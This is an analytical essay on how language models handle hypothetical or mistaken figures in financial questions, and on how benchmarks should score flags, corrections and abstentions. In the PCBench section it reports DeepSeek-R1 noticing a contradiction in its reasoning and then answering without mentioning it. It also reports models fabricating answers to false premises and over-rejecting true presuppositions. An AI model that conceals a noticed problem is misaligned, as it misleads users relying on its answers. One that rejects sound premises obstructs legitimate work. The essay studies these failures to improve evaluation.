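The clearest evidence on contradictions inside a prompt comes from mathematics. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built PCBench from 1,200 deliberately flawed problems. In one, 10% of a library's books are in German, but a later sentence gives the share as 20%. Other problems contain a false inference or a mistake in a partly worked solution. Each problem comes in two versions, one with an instruction to check the premises for errors and one without.

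| Model | Flaws reported without a warning (%) | Flaws reported when told to check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2 | 77.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 57.4 |
| o4-mini | 4.0 | 74.2 |

The gap is largest for o4-mini, which found about three-quarters of the flaws when asked but hardly ever mentioned one otherwise. Direct contradictions, the flaws most like a premise that conflicts with a table, were the easiest. DeepSeek-V3 reported more than 55% of them without being warned. These models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

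A model can notice a contradiction in a question and still not report it, as DeepSeek-R1 did with a knitting problem. The problem states that a girl used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, but also that she used 182 yards, which is half. In its reasoning, the model went over the contradiction repeatedly and considered a misprint. It then settled on 182 and gave its final answer without mentioning the contradiction. Li and colleagues suspect that training rewards complete answers more than objections to the question.

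*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, including ones with false premises. It counted a reply as an abstention if the reply declined to answer or pointed out the problem. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and often gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can represent internally that a problem has no solution and still not state this in their answers.

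When a premise contradicts general knowledge rather than a supplied document, results depend on the model's knowledge of the subject. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) includes 51 questions with false claims about Islamic law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92% of them, while GPT-5 and Grok-4 accepted between 18% and 25%, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86%. A model doesn't need such knowledge to check a figure against a table, so a failure there is more likely to come from not checking the table or not pointing out the error.

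### The cost of looking for errors

Li and colleagues' results on PCBench suggest that telling models to check the premises is an easy way to help them notice mistaken ones. They gave that instruction only with flawed problems, so their results can't show how often it leads a model to object to a sound problem.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared ways of making models check a question's presuppositions on four benchmarks of general and medical questions. In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false presuppositions also rejected more true ones. Fact-checking was the weak point, since models tended to reject claims they couldn't confirm. On one benchmark, Gemini-3-Flash with web search rejected 94% of the false presuppositions and 24% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, with no sources, it rejected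 93% of the false ones and 67% of the true ones.

How much this matters depends on how often users' premises are wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 100 real questions to chatbots and found a false presupposition in about 13. If each question had one presupposition to check, a model with the better of those two results would raise about 12 justified objections and 21 unjustified ones. With false premises this rare, simply answering the question gave the best results overall. Nobody seems to have counted how often users of financial tools misquote a figure. A test in which half the premises are wrong would make a model that objects often look far more useful than it is.

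A model can also accept false premises too readily. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a small on-device model, which refused only 0.7% of answerable questions but made up answers to 69.1% of questions with a false premise.

Adding more checks does not by itself make error detection reliable. When Panda extended the rule-based program from 15 accounting checks to 30, including some that rely on incomplete data, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct statement.

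Checking a premise against a table should give a better trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms than checking it against the world, because the model only has to decide whether the claim matches a particular cell, not whether it is true. An instruction to compare the user's figure with the same item, period and unit in the table should therefore cause fewer false alarms than a general instruction to look for errors. This is an inference from the Cisco case and the news experiment, but it would be easy to test.

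### Treating a hypothetical as a falsehood

Telling a model to look for errors could also make it object to a stated assumption. "Suppose total assets had been 20.98 billion" conflicts with the table, so a model that checks only whether the numbers match would flag it as a mistake. It might then replace the assumed figure with the one in the table and answer a different question.

No published test seems to measure how often models mistake a hypothetical premise for a false claim. The false-premise benchmarks contain claims presented as fact, and TAT-HQA and BizFinBench.v2 don't require models to check their hypothetical questions for mistakes. GPT-5's high score on BizFinBench.v2 shows that it seldom rejects an assumption under an ordinary prompt. The closest evidence of excessive caution is GPT-5.2's overuse of the label "conditional" in CausalT5k. Geng and colleagues found that Claude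 Sonnet 4.5 did the same in 10% of cases. Both models accepted the hypothetical but didn't commit to its consequences, which is a different mistake from calling the premise false.

Researchers could test this directly by writing two versions of a question, one that states the incorrect figure of 20.98 billion as fact and one that introduces it with "suppose", and asking a model both versions with and without an instruction to check for errors. If the instruction works well, the model will correct the figure more often in the first version and still calculate from it in the second.

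## When a model should work within the premise and when it should reject it

A model that notices a conflict between a question and its table can calculate from the user's figure, correct the figure, answer and mention the conflict, or ask what the user meant. Each option is defensible but goes wrong in some cases. Silently replacing the user's figure with the table's is harder to defend, because the user can't tell that the model has answered a different question.

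### Following the premise

The main argument for following the premise is that the user has defined the problem. If someone asks what growth would have been with total assets of 20.98 billion yuan, the correct answer is −3.34%, even though the table gives 20.37 billion. Such questions are also routine in finance. A bank may want to know whether a borrower could still have paid its interest if last year's profit had been a fifth lower. The bank is changing the profit figure on purpose, so a model that used the reported profit would not answer its question.

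The same argument applies to premises about method, such as the team's request to base Amazon's days payable outstanding on year-end payables. *FinanceQA* (Mateega, Georgescu and Tang, 2025), a test written by people who have worked at investment firms, treats that method as an error because the average balance better reflects the whole year. A model should still use the year-end balance if the user specifies it.

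Working within the premise can hide a user's error, since someone who writes "assuming" may be exploring a hypothetical case or misremembering a figure. An answer of just "−3.34%" would look the same in both cases. Repeating the premise in the answer helps a little, because it shows the user which figure the model used, but it doesn't tell someone who misremembers the balance that the one in the table is different.

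### Correcting the figure

A result calculated from a wrong figure can affect a decision. Mateega and colleagues describe how this could happen in an investment firm, where junior analysts produce the numbers and senior staff rely on them without repeating the calculation. An analyst who misquotes Fangda Carbon's total assets in a question to a model might put "down 3.34%" in a memo and leave out the 20.98 billion figure that would have exposed the mistake. Because the model had both the question and the table, its answer may have been the last easy chance to catch the error.

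Correcting the premise can also obstruct legitimate analysis. A user who wanted a what-if result and gets −6.15% instead has to ask again. The correction is itself wrong if the user has a newer filing or the model has misread the table, as GPT-4.1 did with Cisco's current assets. A model can limit the damage by reporting what the table gives without saying the user is wrong.

A person notices when a model wrongly corrects them and can insist in one more message, but nobody notices when the model wrongly accepts a figure. I think this is the best reason for a model to lean towards questioning figures in a conversation, but it no longer applies when no person reads the reply.

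### Answering and flagging

A model can answer within the premise and flag the discrepancy in one sentence: "With total assets of 20.98 billion yuan, the decline is 3.34%; the table gives 20.37 billion, which would make it 6.15%." The flag alerts a user who had the figure wrong and takes only a few seconds to read for one who was exploring a hypothetical.

People stop reading constant warnings. An analyst who runs fifty scenarios on one balance sheet would see fifty notes that the assumed figure differs from the reported one, and a fifty-first note about a real typing error would look just like them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, similarly warns that users may get into the habit of approving everything if an assistant asks permission for every trivial action. OpenAI gives no data for this, and the effect may be weaker for flags because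 they need no click, but the concern is reasonable.

When a model flags a premise that conflicts with the table, it should give the hypothetical rate first if the user stated the premise as an assumption, since that is what the user asked for. If the premise is a mistake, the model should start with the correction and the rate from the table, because a busy reader may copy the first number and skip the rest.

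### Asking first

Asking the user which reading they intend makes sense when the possible readings lead to materially different answers and the model can't easily give them all. The model can state two growth rates in one sentence without asking, but a full valuation of the company includes dozens of items that depend on total assets, and building it on the wrong figure could waste hours.

A clarifying question delays the work, and sometimes nobody is there to answer it. When a program sends a model 5,000 filings overnight, for example, nobody is available to explain what "assuming" meant in the prompt. Even in a conversation, a user who wanted a one-line calculation will find a clarifying question more annoying than a reply with two rates. A model can often answer on the likelier reading and ask about the other in the same message.

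### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that bear on these choices. The OpenAI provisions below come from the 27 October 2025 version of its document. Anthropic's come from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company published on 21 January 2026 and uses in training its Claude models.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
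| Hypotheticals | A model may state untrue things in counterfactual reasoning, where a reasonable user would not expect the truth | An accurate answer within a framework is not deceptive if the context makes the framework clear |
| A user who may be mistaken | Confirm before any costly action; note a discrepancy briefly, then respect the user's decision | Point out a problem without necessarily fixing it; voice concerns, but respect the user's wishes |
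| Unclear requests | Usually answer and state the assumption; ask if a wrong guess would cost too much | Look for the most plausible interpretation; ask when the ambiguity is genuine |
| Leaving something out | Deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding is a form of lying | A weak duty to volunteer information and a stronger duty not to deceive |

Both companies clearly allow a model to follow a stated assumption. Askell and colleagues give the example of a user asking what a tarot card means. Claude can explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot works, because the context shows that it is answering within the practice of tarot, and the user can still ask about tarot itself. Similarly, "Suppose total assets had been 20.98 billion" shows that the answer will rest on that assumption.

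This reasoning is harder to apply to a figure that the user presents as fact, because the user doesn't know that there is a framework. An answer calculated from the figure implies that the figure is sound. Askell and colleagues count technically true statements and misleading implications as deception, at least when the model is trying to create a false impression. For OpenAI, a model that noticed the conflict and didn't mention it would come close to lying by omission. Both documents therefore favour flagging the conflict briefly. OpenAI does not want these notes to become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". In its example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the assistant states the scientific consensus once more and then drops the subject.

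A model could mention that the premise differs from the table and still do the calculation as asked. In a similar coding example from Anthropic, a user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it finds but need not fix them.

In OpenAI's example on clarifying questions, a user asks about colleges in Rochester. The assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant another Rochester, rather than start by asking which one. But if the assistant is about to do something expensive or irreversible and a message contains contradictory information, OpenAI says it should lean towards checking first, because the user may have mistyped or misremembered something. This stricter guidance would apply to making a trade based on a growth rate, but not to just giving the rate in a chat.

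OpenAI has since revised its document twice, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The revision of 18 December 2025 mostly concerned teenagers. The revision of 18 August 2026 "clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises", but the notes don't describe the new rule. The current wording may therefore be more specific than the provisions in the table.

These documents describe what the companies want, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave accordingly.

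### Making assumptions visible

ISAE 3400, the international standard for examining prospective financial information, separates forecasts, which rest on management's best estimates, from projections, which may rest on hypothetical assumptions about events that management may not expect. A company that uses such assumptions must disclose them and make clear that they are hypothetical. The accountant examining the projection doesn't need evidence that the assumptions will come true, only that they suit the projection's purpose and are not clearly unrealistic.

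The standard concerns the future, while most counterfactual premises in these tests concern past accounts. The reason for the rule still applies, because people often see a number without having seen the question. If someone pastes "Total assets fell 3.34%" into a report, the report makes a false claim, whereas "total assets would have fallen 3.34% if they had ended 2024 at 20.98 billion yuan" is still true without the question. This label is not quite a flag, since it names the assumption without comparing it with the table. It is short enough that a model could include it in every hypothetical answer and bother few readers.

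A model should disclose its own assumptions for the same reason. Some of the questions in FinanceQA require a figure that the filing doesn't contain. One asks for an estimate of the variable lease assets of Costco, the American retailer, in 2023. The annual report gives the company's variable lease costs, its operating lease costs and its operating lease assets. The analyst assumes that the two kinds of lease have the same ratio of assets to costs, which gives:

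variable lease assets = operating lease assets × (variable lease costs / operating lease costs)

With invented figures of 2,000 for the operating lease assets, 200 for their costs and 50 for the variable costs, the estimate is 500. Mateega and colleagues expect the analyst to note the assumption. It needs noting because a reader who sees only the 500 can't challenge it, and an accountant could well want to, since lease standards keep many variable payments off the balance sheet.

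In January 2025, models did very badly on questions that needed an added assumption. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 70B each got 2.2% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 4.3%, compared with 32% to 45% on questions about the same kind of filing that needed no such assumption. The scores don't show how often the models disclosed what they had assumed, and the prompt asked for a concise answer, which does little to encourage disclosure. All four models are nearly two years old or older, so current ones probably do much better.

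The same applies to the invented company with revenue of 1,100. An answer of "45.5%" assumes that costs stayed at 600, and the model should say so. Disclosure matters more for the model's own assumptions than for the user's, because the user already knows the premise about revenue but won't know the assumption about costs unless the model states it.

### Matching the response to the conflict

The arguments so far suggest that no single response suits every conflict. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion about search results, which often disagree. They collected 458 queries with the pages Google returned for them. Two annotators independently classified each set of pages by type of disagreement and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. Each type has its own expected behaviour, based on what a person would typically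 do. The last column below adds a financial counterpart.

| Type | Queries | Expected behaviour | Counterpart in a financial question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly | The user rounds 20.372 billion to 20.4 billion |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the answers without presenting a debate | The user quotes total assets for the whole group, and the table covers only the parent company |
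| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Summarise the views neutrally | Two analysts adjust the same profit figure differently |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the newer source | The company has restated the figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | Disregard the inaccurate source | The user has the figure wrong |

One of their queries shows why a model should look for context before it chooses how to respond. Search snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" give 1933, 1937 and 1955, which seem to contradict each other. The full articles show that the dates refer to different events, such as the start of a division or the release of a car. Similarly, a note to the accounts can explain an apparent conflict between two balances.

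The scheme needs two changes to fit counterfactual premises. First, all the web pages are presented as true, so there is no category for a stated assumption. A model would first have to decide whether the premise is a claim or an assumption, follow it if it is an assumption, and otherwise sort the conflict into one of the five types. Second, the expected response to misinformation is to ignore the bad source and answer from a good one. This works when the bad source is a web page, but a user has a stake in the answer. Ignoring the user's premise without comment is silent substitution, so the model also has to flag the premise as false.

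Cattan and colleagues found that models often failed to respond appropriately to the type of conflict, but did substantially better when prompted to identify the type first. A financial prompt could similarly ask a model to decide, before calculating, whether a premise is hypothetical, mistaken or newer than the table. This might avoid some of the false alarms that come from simply telling models to look for errors, but it is untested.

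### How sure a model needs to be

Even with a good classification, the user's meaning will sometimes be unclear. A mathematical argument by Pham Van and Tran applies here, although they wrote about models choosing between supplied facts and their own memory. They score a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. Let p be the share of users who know that their figure differs from the table and want the hypothetical result. A model that always follows the premise averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and a model that always corrects it averages 1 − 2p. If p is known, choosing the rule with the higher average scores better than always following when p is below 1/2, and better than always correcting when p is above 1/2.

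Flagging adds a third option. Suppose that an answer with both rates serves every user, at a cost c for the extra reading. It scores 1 − c, which beats following when

p < 1 − c/2.

If c, the penalty for making the user read another sentence, is 0.1, the model should flag unless it is at least 95% sure that the user knows about the difference. If accepting a mistake loses nine points instead of one, perhaps because the answer feeds into a loan decision, the threshold rises to 99%. If the user has already seen dozens of flags and c has risen to 0.4, the threshold falls to 80%, assuming a mistake still loses one point. Asking first scores 1 − d, where d is the penalty for the delay, so it beats a flag only when d is less than c.

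These values are invented, but the formula helps explain why the earlier arguments conflict. People who worry about hidden errors assume that mistakes do a lot of harm, while those who worry about ignored warnings assume a high c. Words such as "suppose" and "instead" push p close to 1, so a clearly marked hypothetical usually needs no flag.

Askell and colleagues suggest a way to think about p. Because many people send Claude the same message for different reasons, Askell and colleagues advise it to imagine 1,000 users sending that message and to choose the best policy for all of them. If 1,000 analysts wrote "assuming total assets of 20.98 billion", perhaps 100 would have the figure wrong. Nobody has measured the actual share, but if p is 90%, the model should, under the formula, flag the figure for any c below 0.2.

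The size of the disagreement is a poor substitute for p. Pham Van and Tran also tested AdaCAD, a form of contrastive decoding that gives the supplied text more weight the further that text moves the model from its own answer. When Llama knew the right answer but the supplied facts were wrong, AdaCAD raised Llama's share of wrong answers from 20% to 70%. A large gap shows that two sources conflict, but generally not which one is right. Finance has some exceptions, such as two figures that differ by a factor of exactly 1,000, which suggests that someone has mixed up thousands and millions.

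### When only a program reads the answer

A model's output often goes straight into other software, though much of this reasoning assumes that a person reads the reply. BizFinBench.v2's format has a single numeric field, which leaves no room for a flag or a question. The model should follow a stated assumption in these cases, since whoever wrote the program presumably meant it. For example, someone running a script that raises every company's assets by 3% to see what happens wants the results, not an objection for each company.

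A figure asserted as fact is harder to handle. OpenAI gives an example in which a developer wants code translated from Python to JavaScript and will accept only valid code as output. The assistant assumes the code will run in Node.js, rather than asking, and says so in a comment, which the software ignores but a person can read later. A financial system could have a similar place for notes, such as an optional "warning" field beside the answer. Adding this field is the developer's job, and it would solve most of the problem.

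Without such a field, the model has to return either a number that may reflect the user's mistake or an error code that stops the calculation. Stopping seems better if the number would trigger a payment or a trade. In a table that someone will check later, a missing entry may be a bigger nuisance than a slightly wrong one. The model should also be fairly sure that no person is reading, and Askell and colleagues consider it riskier to assume wrongly that nobody is there than to assume wrongly that somebody is.

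### Recommended responses

The table gives the response that the arguments best support in each case. A premise is impossible if, for example, it puts retail revenue at 1,200 when total revenue is fixed at 1,000.

| Case | Best-supported response | Where reasonable people differ |
|---|---|---|
| The question marks the figure as hypothetical | Follow the premise and name it in the answer | Whether to add the reported figure, which helps someone who sees only the answer but clutters a long series of scenarios |
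| The question asserts the figure as fact | State what the table gives and answer from it, leaving room for a newer source | Whether to give the rate on the user's figure as well; it saves a message if the user is right, but someone may copy the wrong number |
| The wording is ambiguous | Give both results, and ask first only before long or irreversible work | How likely a mistake has to be before the second result is worth the space |
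| The premise is impossible | Explain which figures cannot hold together and ask which one to change | Whether to offer a result for the nearest premise that works, which may be a poor guess at what the user wanted |
| Only a program reads the output | Follow a stated assumption; for a figure asserted as fact, use a warning field if there is one | Whether to return a number or an error when there is no such field |

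## How to score the answers

Most of the benchmarks described so far cannot give credit for these responses, because they only compare a number with an answer key. The key for the inventories question in TAT-HQA is −30,000. A model scores zero if it answers −29,253 from the table's own figure, refuses, subtracts incorrectly, or returns the right number in the wrong format. A model that adds a useful flag to −30,000 scores no higher than one that doesn't. NExT++ accepts only an answer and a scale, such as "thousand", for each question, so the model couldn't submit the flag anyway.

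In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize financial benchmarks in general because a score for the final answer alone doesn't show why a model failed. They sort errors on their own questions about SEC filings into 13 types, covering retrieval, generation, financial reasoning and comprehension. A test of counterfactual premises can use far fewer types.

### What to record

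A scorer can separate the main cases by recording four things about each reply:

- the number that the model gives as its main answer, converted to a common sign and unit
- the candidate answer that this number matches, which may come from the premise, the reported figure or another source such as memory (or there may be no match)
- whether the reply flags the conflict
- whether the model abstains

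A program can score the first two if the reply has a regular format. It computes the candidate answers in advance, as in the matching test for silent substitution, and compares the model's number with each. Someone usually has to read the reply to identify flags and abstentions.

Arithmetic and formatting errors count as "no match", which keeps them separate from rejected premises. Storing the full reply also helps. For example, a scorer who kept only Grok-4's final answer to the Fangda Carbon question would miss that its working was correct. If a reply gives two results equal weight, the scorer should record both instead of guessing which is the final answer.

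### How far apart the two answers must be

Scorers usually allow some tolerance for rounding. If the tolerance is too wide, a number can match both the premise answer and the source answer, so nobody can tell which figure the model used.

Let P be the answer from the premise, S the answer from the source and t the relative tolerance. A number matches P if it lies within t|P| of it, and S if it lies within t|S|. For two answers of the same sign, the accepted ranges are separate only if

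|P − S| > t(|P| + |S|).

Answers of opposite signs are separate at any tolerance below 100%. In the inventories question, P is −30,000 and S is −29,253. They differ by 747, and their absolute values add up to 59,253.

| Tolerance | Range around −30,000 | Range around −29,253 | Separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −30,300 to −29,700 | −29,546 to −28,960 | Yes |
| 5% | −31,500 to −28,500 | −30,716 to −27,790 | No |

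The limit is 747 / 59,253, or about 1.26%. Slightly above it, the two answers still get different marks, but a number between them can match both. At 2%, for example, −29,600 matches both. From about 2.5%, −29,253 also matches the other answer.

The Fangda Carbon question is much safer because its two growth rates, −0.0334 and −0.0615, stay separate up to a relative tolerance of almost 30%. A relative tolerance can be too strict when the answer is close to zero, though. A model that rounds the decline to 3.3% is off by slightly more than 1%, so it would fail at a 1% tolerance despite using the right figure. An absolute tolerance avoids this problem. If the scorer accepts anything within a distance *a* of the key, the two answers must differ by more than 2*a* for the scorer to tell them apart. With a tolerance of 0.001, a tenth of a percentage point, the rounded answer passes and the two growth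 rates stay well separated.

Test makers can also choose the premise to suit the tolerance. To keep the inventories answers apart at a 5% tolerance, they would have to lower finished goods by about 3,080 instead of 747. With more than two candidate answers, every pair has to meet the condition. If a pair doesn't, the scorer can narrow the tolerance or leave the question out of any count of silent substitutions.

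### Changing only the wording

Even with well-separated answers, a test made up entirely of hypotheticals can't show whether a model understands them. A model that accepts every number a user supplies would get full marks. One solution is the paired test suggested earlier, in which two versions of a question share the same table and the same number:

- "If finished goods in 2019 had been $132,935 thousand, what would the change from 2018 have been?"
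- "Finished goods were $132,935 thousand in 2019. What was the change from 2018?"

The arithmetic is equally hard in both versions, so a difference between the replies comes from the wording, or from chance if the model's answers vary between runs. The model should use the figure in the first version and point out the conflict in the second, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The detection rate is the share of mistaken premises that the model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of hypotheticals that it wrongly objects to.

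| Model | Mistakes flagged | Hypotheticals rejected | Average accuracy | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the premise | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Always rejects the premise | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| Usually responds to the wording | 70 | 10 | 80% | 0.60 |

When both kinds of question are equally common, the last two columns contain the same information. The difference is more useful when they aren't. In a test with 900 hypotheticals and 100 mistakes, a model that always follows the premise would be right 90% of the time, but the difference would still be 0. (Statisticians call it Youden's index.)

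With 100 questions of each kind, the 0.60 is uncertain by about 0.11 either way. Comparing two similar models therefore takes several hundred pairs.

A stricter score counts only the pairs in which the model handles both versions correctly. The third model in the table would get between 60 and 70 of the 100 pairs, depending on how many of its errors fall on the same questions. The other two models would get none.

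The test also needs a third version in which the user states the correct figure, 133,682. Without it, a model could score well by objecting to every number the user states as fact. The risk is real, because several strong models tested in FinVerBench flagged every correct set of accounts.

### Notes that are not objections

A model can answer a hypothetical correctly and still mention the table's figure: "The change would have been −30,000 (the table gives finished goods of 133,682)." This shouldn't count as a false alarm, because the model has done the calculation the user asked for.

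A reply should count as an objection if the model calculates its main answer from the table instead of the assumed figure, refuses because of the conflict, or tells the user that the assumed figure is a mistake. This definition can completely change the result for a model that follows the premise but adds a note to every reply. If every note on a hypothetical counts as an objection, the model's detection rate and false-alarm rate are both 1.00, so the difference is 0. If harmless notes don't count, the false-alarm rate falls to 0 and the difference is 1.00.

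The second result is fairer to the model's users, who always learn about the conflict, but it overstates how well the model understands the wording. The model gave the same reply to both versions, and its main answer was still −30,000 when the user asserted the figure as fact. Scorers should therefore report how often the main answer was right as well as how often the model flagged the conflict.

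### Answer formats

This scoring works only if the format lets the model reply fully. The prompt that Guo and colleagues print with the Fangda Carbon question includes an instruction to provide reasoning, but the single answer field leaves no room for reasoning or a flag. A low flag rate in such a test results from the format, so it doesn't show whether the model noticed the counterfactual premise.

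The stock "unable to calculate" sentence in the same prompt makes sense in the benchmark's ordinary calculation task, where some questions may be unanswerable. In a counterfactual question, it lets a model that is unsure about the premise avoid answering. It also gives the wrong reason for not answering, since the data are not missing when the question and the table disagree.

DeepSeek-R1's reply with that sentence, as printed, lacks the quotation marks that the format requires around text. A strict program would count it as a formatting error, while a person would call it an abstention. Scorers need to decide in advance which label takes priority, and it is simplest to record both.

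A better format would include the answer, the 2024 figure the model used and an optional comment. Recording the figure would expose most silent substitutions without any matching. It might also reduce them, because a model that has to write down its input may be more likely to recheck the premise.

The name of the comment field matters too. A field called "errors in the question" would act as an instruction to look for errors, which strongly affects what models report, as the PCBench results showed. A neutral label such as "comment" is closer to normal use. Test makers could measure these effects by running the same questions in three answer formats (a number alone, a number with an optional comment, and free text), then repeating each run without the sentence about missing data.

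### Weighing answers against refusals

In *Expect the Unexpected*, Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) had to balance two similar kinds of failure, declining when the model can answer and answering when it can't. Their benchmark, FailSafeQA, has 220 examples based on the annual reports of American companies, each in several versions. The model should answer the original question and versions of it that are misspelled, incomplete or in everyday language. It should also answer the original question when the report contains simulated scanning errors. It should decline when the report is missing or has nothing to do with the question.

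Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rates each reply from 1 to 6, and a rating of 4 or more is a pass. Robustness, R, is the share of examples in which the model passes all five answerable versions. Context grounding, G, is its average pass rate on the two unanswerable ones. Kamble and colleagues combine them into a compliance score:

compliance = (1 + β²)RG / (β²G + R)

They set β to 0.5, which gives more weight to declining properly. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest robustness of the 24 models, at 0.90, but a grounding score of only 0.59. Its compliance was therefore 1.25 × 0.90 × 0.59 / (0.25 × 0.59 + 0.90) = 0.63. Palmyra-Fin-128k-Instruct scored 0.83 and 0.80, for the best compliance of 0.81. (Writer, the company that published the benchmark, also makes Palmyra.)

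A model that always answers has a G of 0, and one that always refuses has an R of 0, so both get a compliance of 0. The formula would also work for paired wording, with R as the share of hypotheticals that the model accepts and G as the share of mistakes that it flags. The model that accepted 90 of 100 hypotheticals and flagged 70 of 100 mistakes would get 0.73. Choosing β means deciding which error is worse, so a scorer should always publish both rates beside the combined score.

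The rating rules transfer less well to questions with a stated assumption. When the report is missing, a reply gets a 3 if it notes this and then answers from general knowledge, and a 2 if it attempts an answer while noting the gap, both of which are failing scores. This is defensible for a missing document, because the answer has no reliable basis. For a stated assumption, a similar rule would fail a model for giving −30,000 with a harmless note.

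Kamble and colleagues report, as one of their main findings, that o3-mini fabricated information in 41% of cases. That figure is 1 − 0.59, so it counts every failure as fabrication. Some of those failures may have been answers with an honest caveat, which is a much less serious fault.

### When a language model is the judge

A program can compare numbers, but recognising a flag in free text takes a person or a language model. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that a language-model judge can perform badly on financial answers. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a question, the evidence and a proposed answer, but not the answer key, and asked it to accept or reject the answer.

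They compared this judge with their own method, also called FinVerify. A language model first extracts the figures behind an answer, with a quotation from the evidence for each one. A program then discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the evidence and applies fixed checks to the sources, periods, units, arithmetic and formulas. The program accepts an answer only if every applicable check passes, rejects it if a check proves an error, and otherwise abstains.

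In one example, the proposed answer for Texas Instruments' current assets was $8,946 million. This was the correct sum of the four items the language model had found, but the company's filing also includes a fifth item in the total, inventory of $4,804 million. The program calculated a total of $13,750 million and rejected the answer.

The two methods judged the same 600 answers to FinQA questions:

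| Outcome | Language-model judge | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 150 | 397 |
| Rejected a correct answer | 333 | 46 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 26 | 49 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 67 | 25 |
| Made no decision | 24 | 83 |

The judge rejected 333 of the 483 correct answers, or 69%. It rejected 72% of the wrong answers that contained a number, so its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate was only 0.03. Its verdicts therefore gave almost no information about whether an answer was right. FinVerify scored about 0.17 on the same measure. It rejected far fewer correct answers, but it let through about half of the wrong ones and abstained more often.

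The pattern reversed on 357 longer answers from financial agents. The judge rejected only 12 correct answers, while FinVerify rejected 65, but the judge accepted 120 of the 190 wrong answers, while FinVerify accepted only 21. FinVerify had access to the underlying filing tables for these answers, and the judge did not. Because a judge can be too strict on one task and too lenient on another, no fixed correction to its scores will work.

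The judge was a small model with a simple prompt, and it had to decide whether each answer was right without an answer key. Judging is easier with the key, as in FailSafeQA, where the judge also sees the relevant passages. The FinQA result is a strong reason to supply the key, but it doesn't show that all language-model judges are unreliable.

FinVerify would also have trouble with counterfactual premises, because it checks that each number used in a calculation appears in the evidence, and 132,935 appears only in the question. Guan and colleagues let a formula stated in the question override the standard one, but they describe no such exception for a figure. Their method would probably abstain on a correct answer of −30,000, or reject it for contradicting the filing. When a question is hypothetical, any checker that compares answers with the source needs to include the premise in its evidence.

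It is safest to have a program check the numbers and to ask the judge narrow questions, such as "Does the reply state that the table has a different value?" and "Does it call the user's figure a mistake?" *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with long research reports. It breaks the marking of 220 questions into 11,543 yes-or-no criteria, and three language models vote on each one.

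The voting rule matters when the score counts false alarms. In Fin-RATE, Jiang and colleagues also use three judges, but they combine the judges' lists of error types, so one judge is enough to record an error. Suppose each judge wrongly reports an objection in 5% of replies, and their mistakes are independent. Counting an objection whenever any judge reports one would give a false-alarm rate of about 14%, while a majority vote would give less than 1%. Real judges tend to make some of the same mistakes, so voting helps less than this. Researchers could measure the actual benefit using a few hundred replies marked by people.

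### Faulty and ambiguous questions

Even a good scoring rule can't fix a question that has two reasonable answers. One question in BizFinBench.v2 assumes that Sichuan Expressway's operating cash flow "increased by 21% in 2024". The increase could be from the 2023 figure, which is the usual meaning of the phrase, or from the reported 2024 figure, which a test maker might raise to create a counterfactual.

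With invented cash flows of 100 in 2021, 150 in 2023 and 200 in 2024, the first reading gives a 2024 figure of 181.5 and compound growth of 22.0% a year from 2021. The second gives 242 and 34.3%, so no sensible tolerance would cover both answers.

The key, 41.5977, is almost certainly a percentage, although the prompt asks for a decimal. As a decimal, it would mean growth of about 4,160% a year, or a 77,000-fold increase in three years. At 41.5977% a year, cash flow would grow to 2.84 times its 2021 level, which is at least possible.

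The prompt allows percentages when the formula multiplies by 100%, but the compound growth formula that Guo and colleagues print with another question has no such step. A model that follows the instructions and returns 0.4160 could therefore lose the point. The printed example leaves out the company's own cash flows, so a reader can't check which base the key uses. Anyone with the accounts could check, because the key requires either the 2023 or the reported 2024 figure to be about 2.35 times the 2021 figure.

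FinVerify's formula check treats a number as equal to the same number multiplied or divided by 100, which could solve the format problem. This works for growth rates, but it would hide real errors in amounts of money, because the Chinese unit of ten thousand differs from a million by a factor of 100.

The answer to the CSI Solar question, on growth "for the three years from 2022 to 2024", also depends on which year is used as the base. The table mixes three units in one row. Converted to millions of yuan, the profits are 1,613 for 2020, 35 for 2021, 2,157 for 2022, 2,903 for 2023 and 2,247 for 2024.

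| Starting year | Years of growth | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3 | (2,247.35 / 34.98)^(1/3) − 1 | 3.005 |
| 2022 | 2 | (2,247.35 / 2,156.85)^(1/2) − 1 | 0.0208 |
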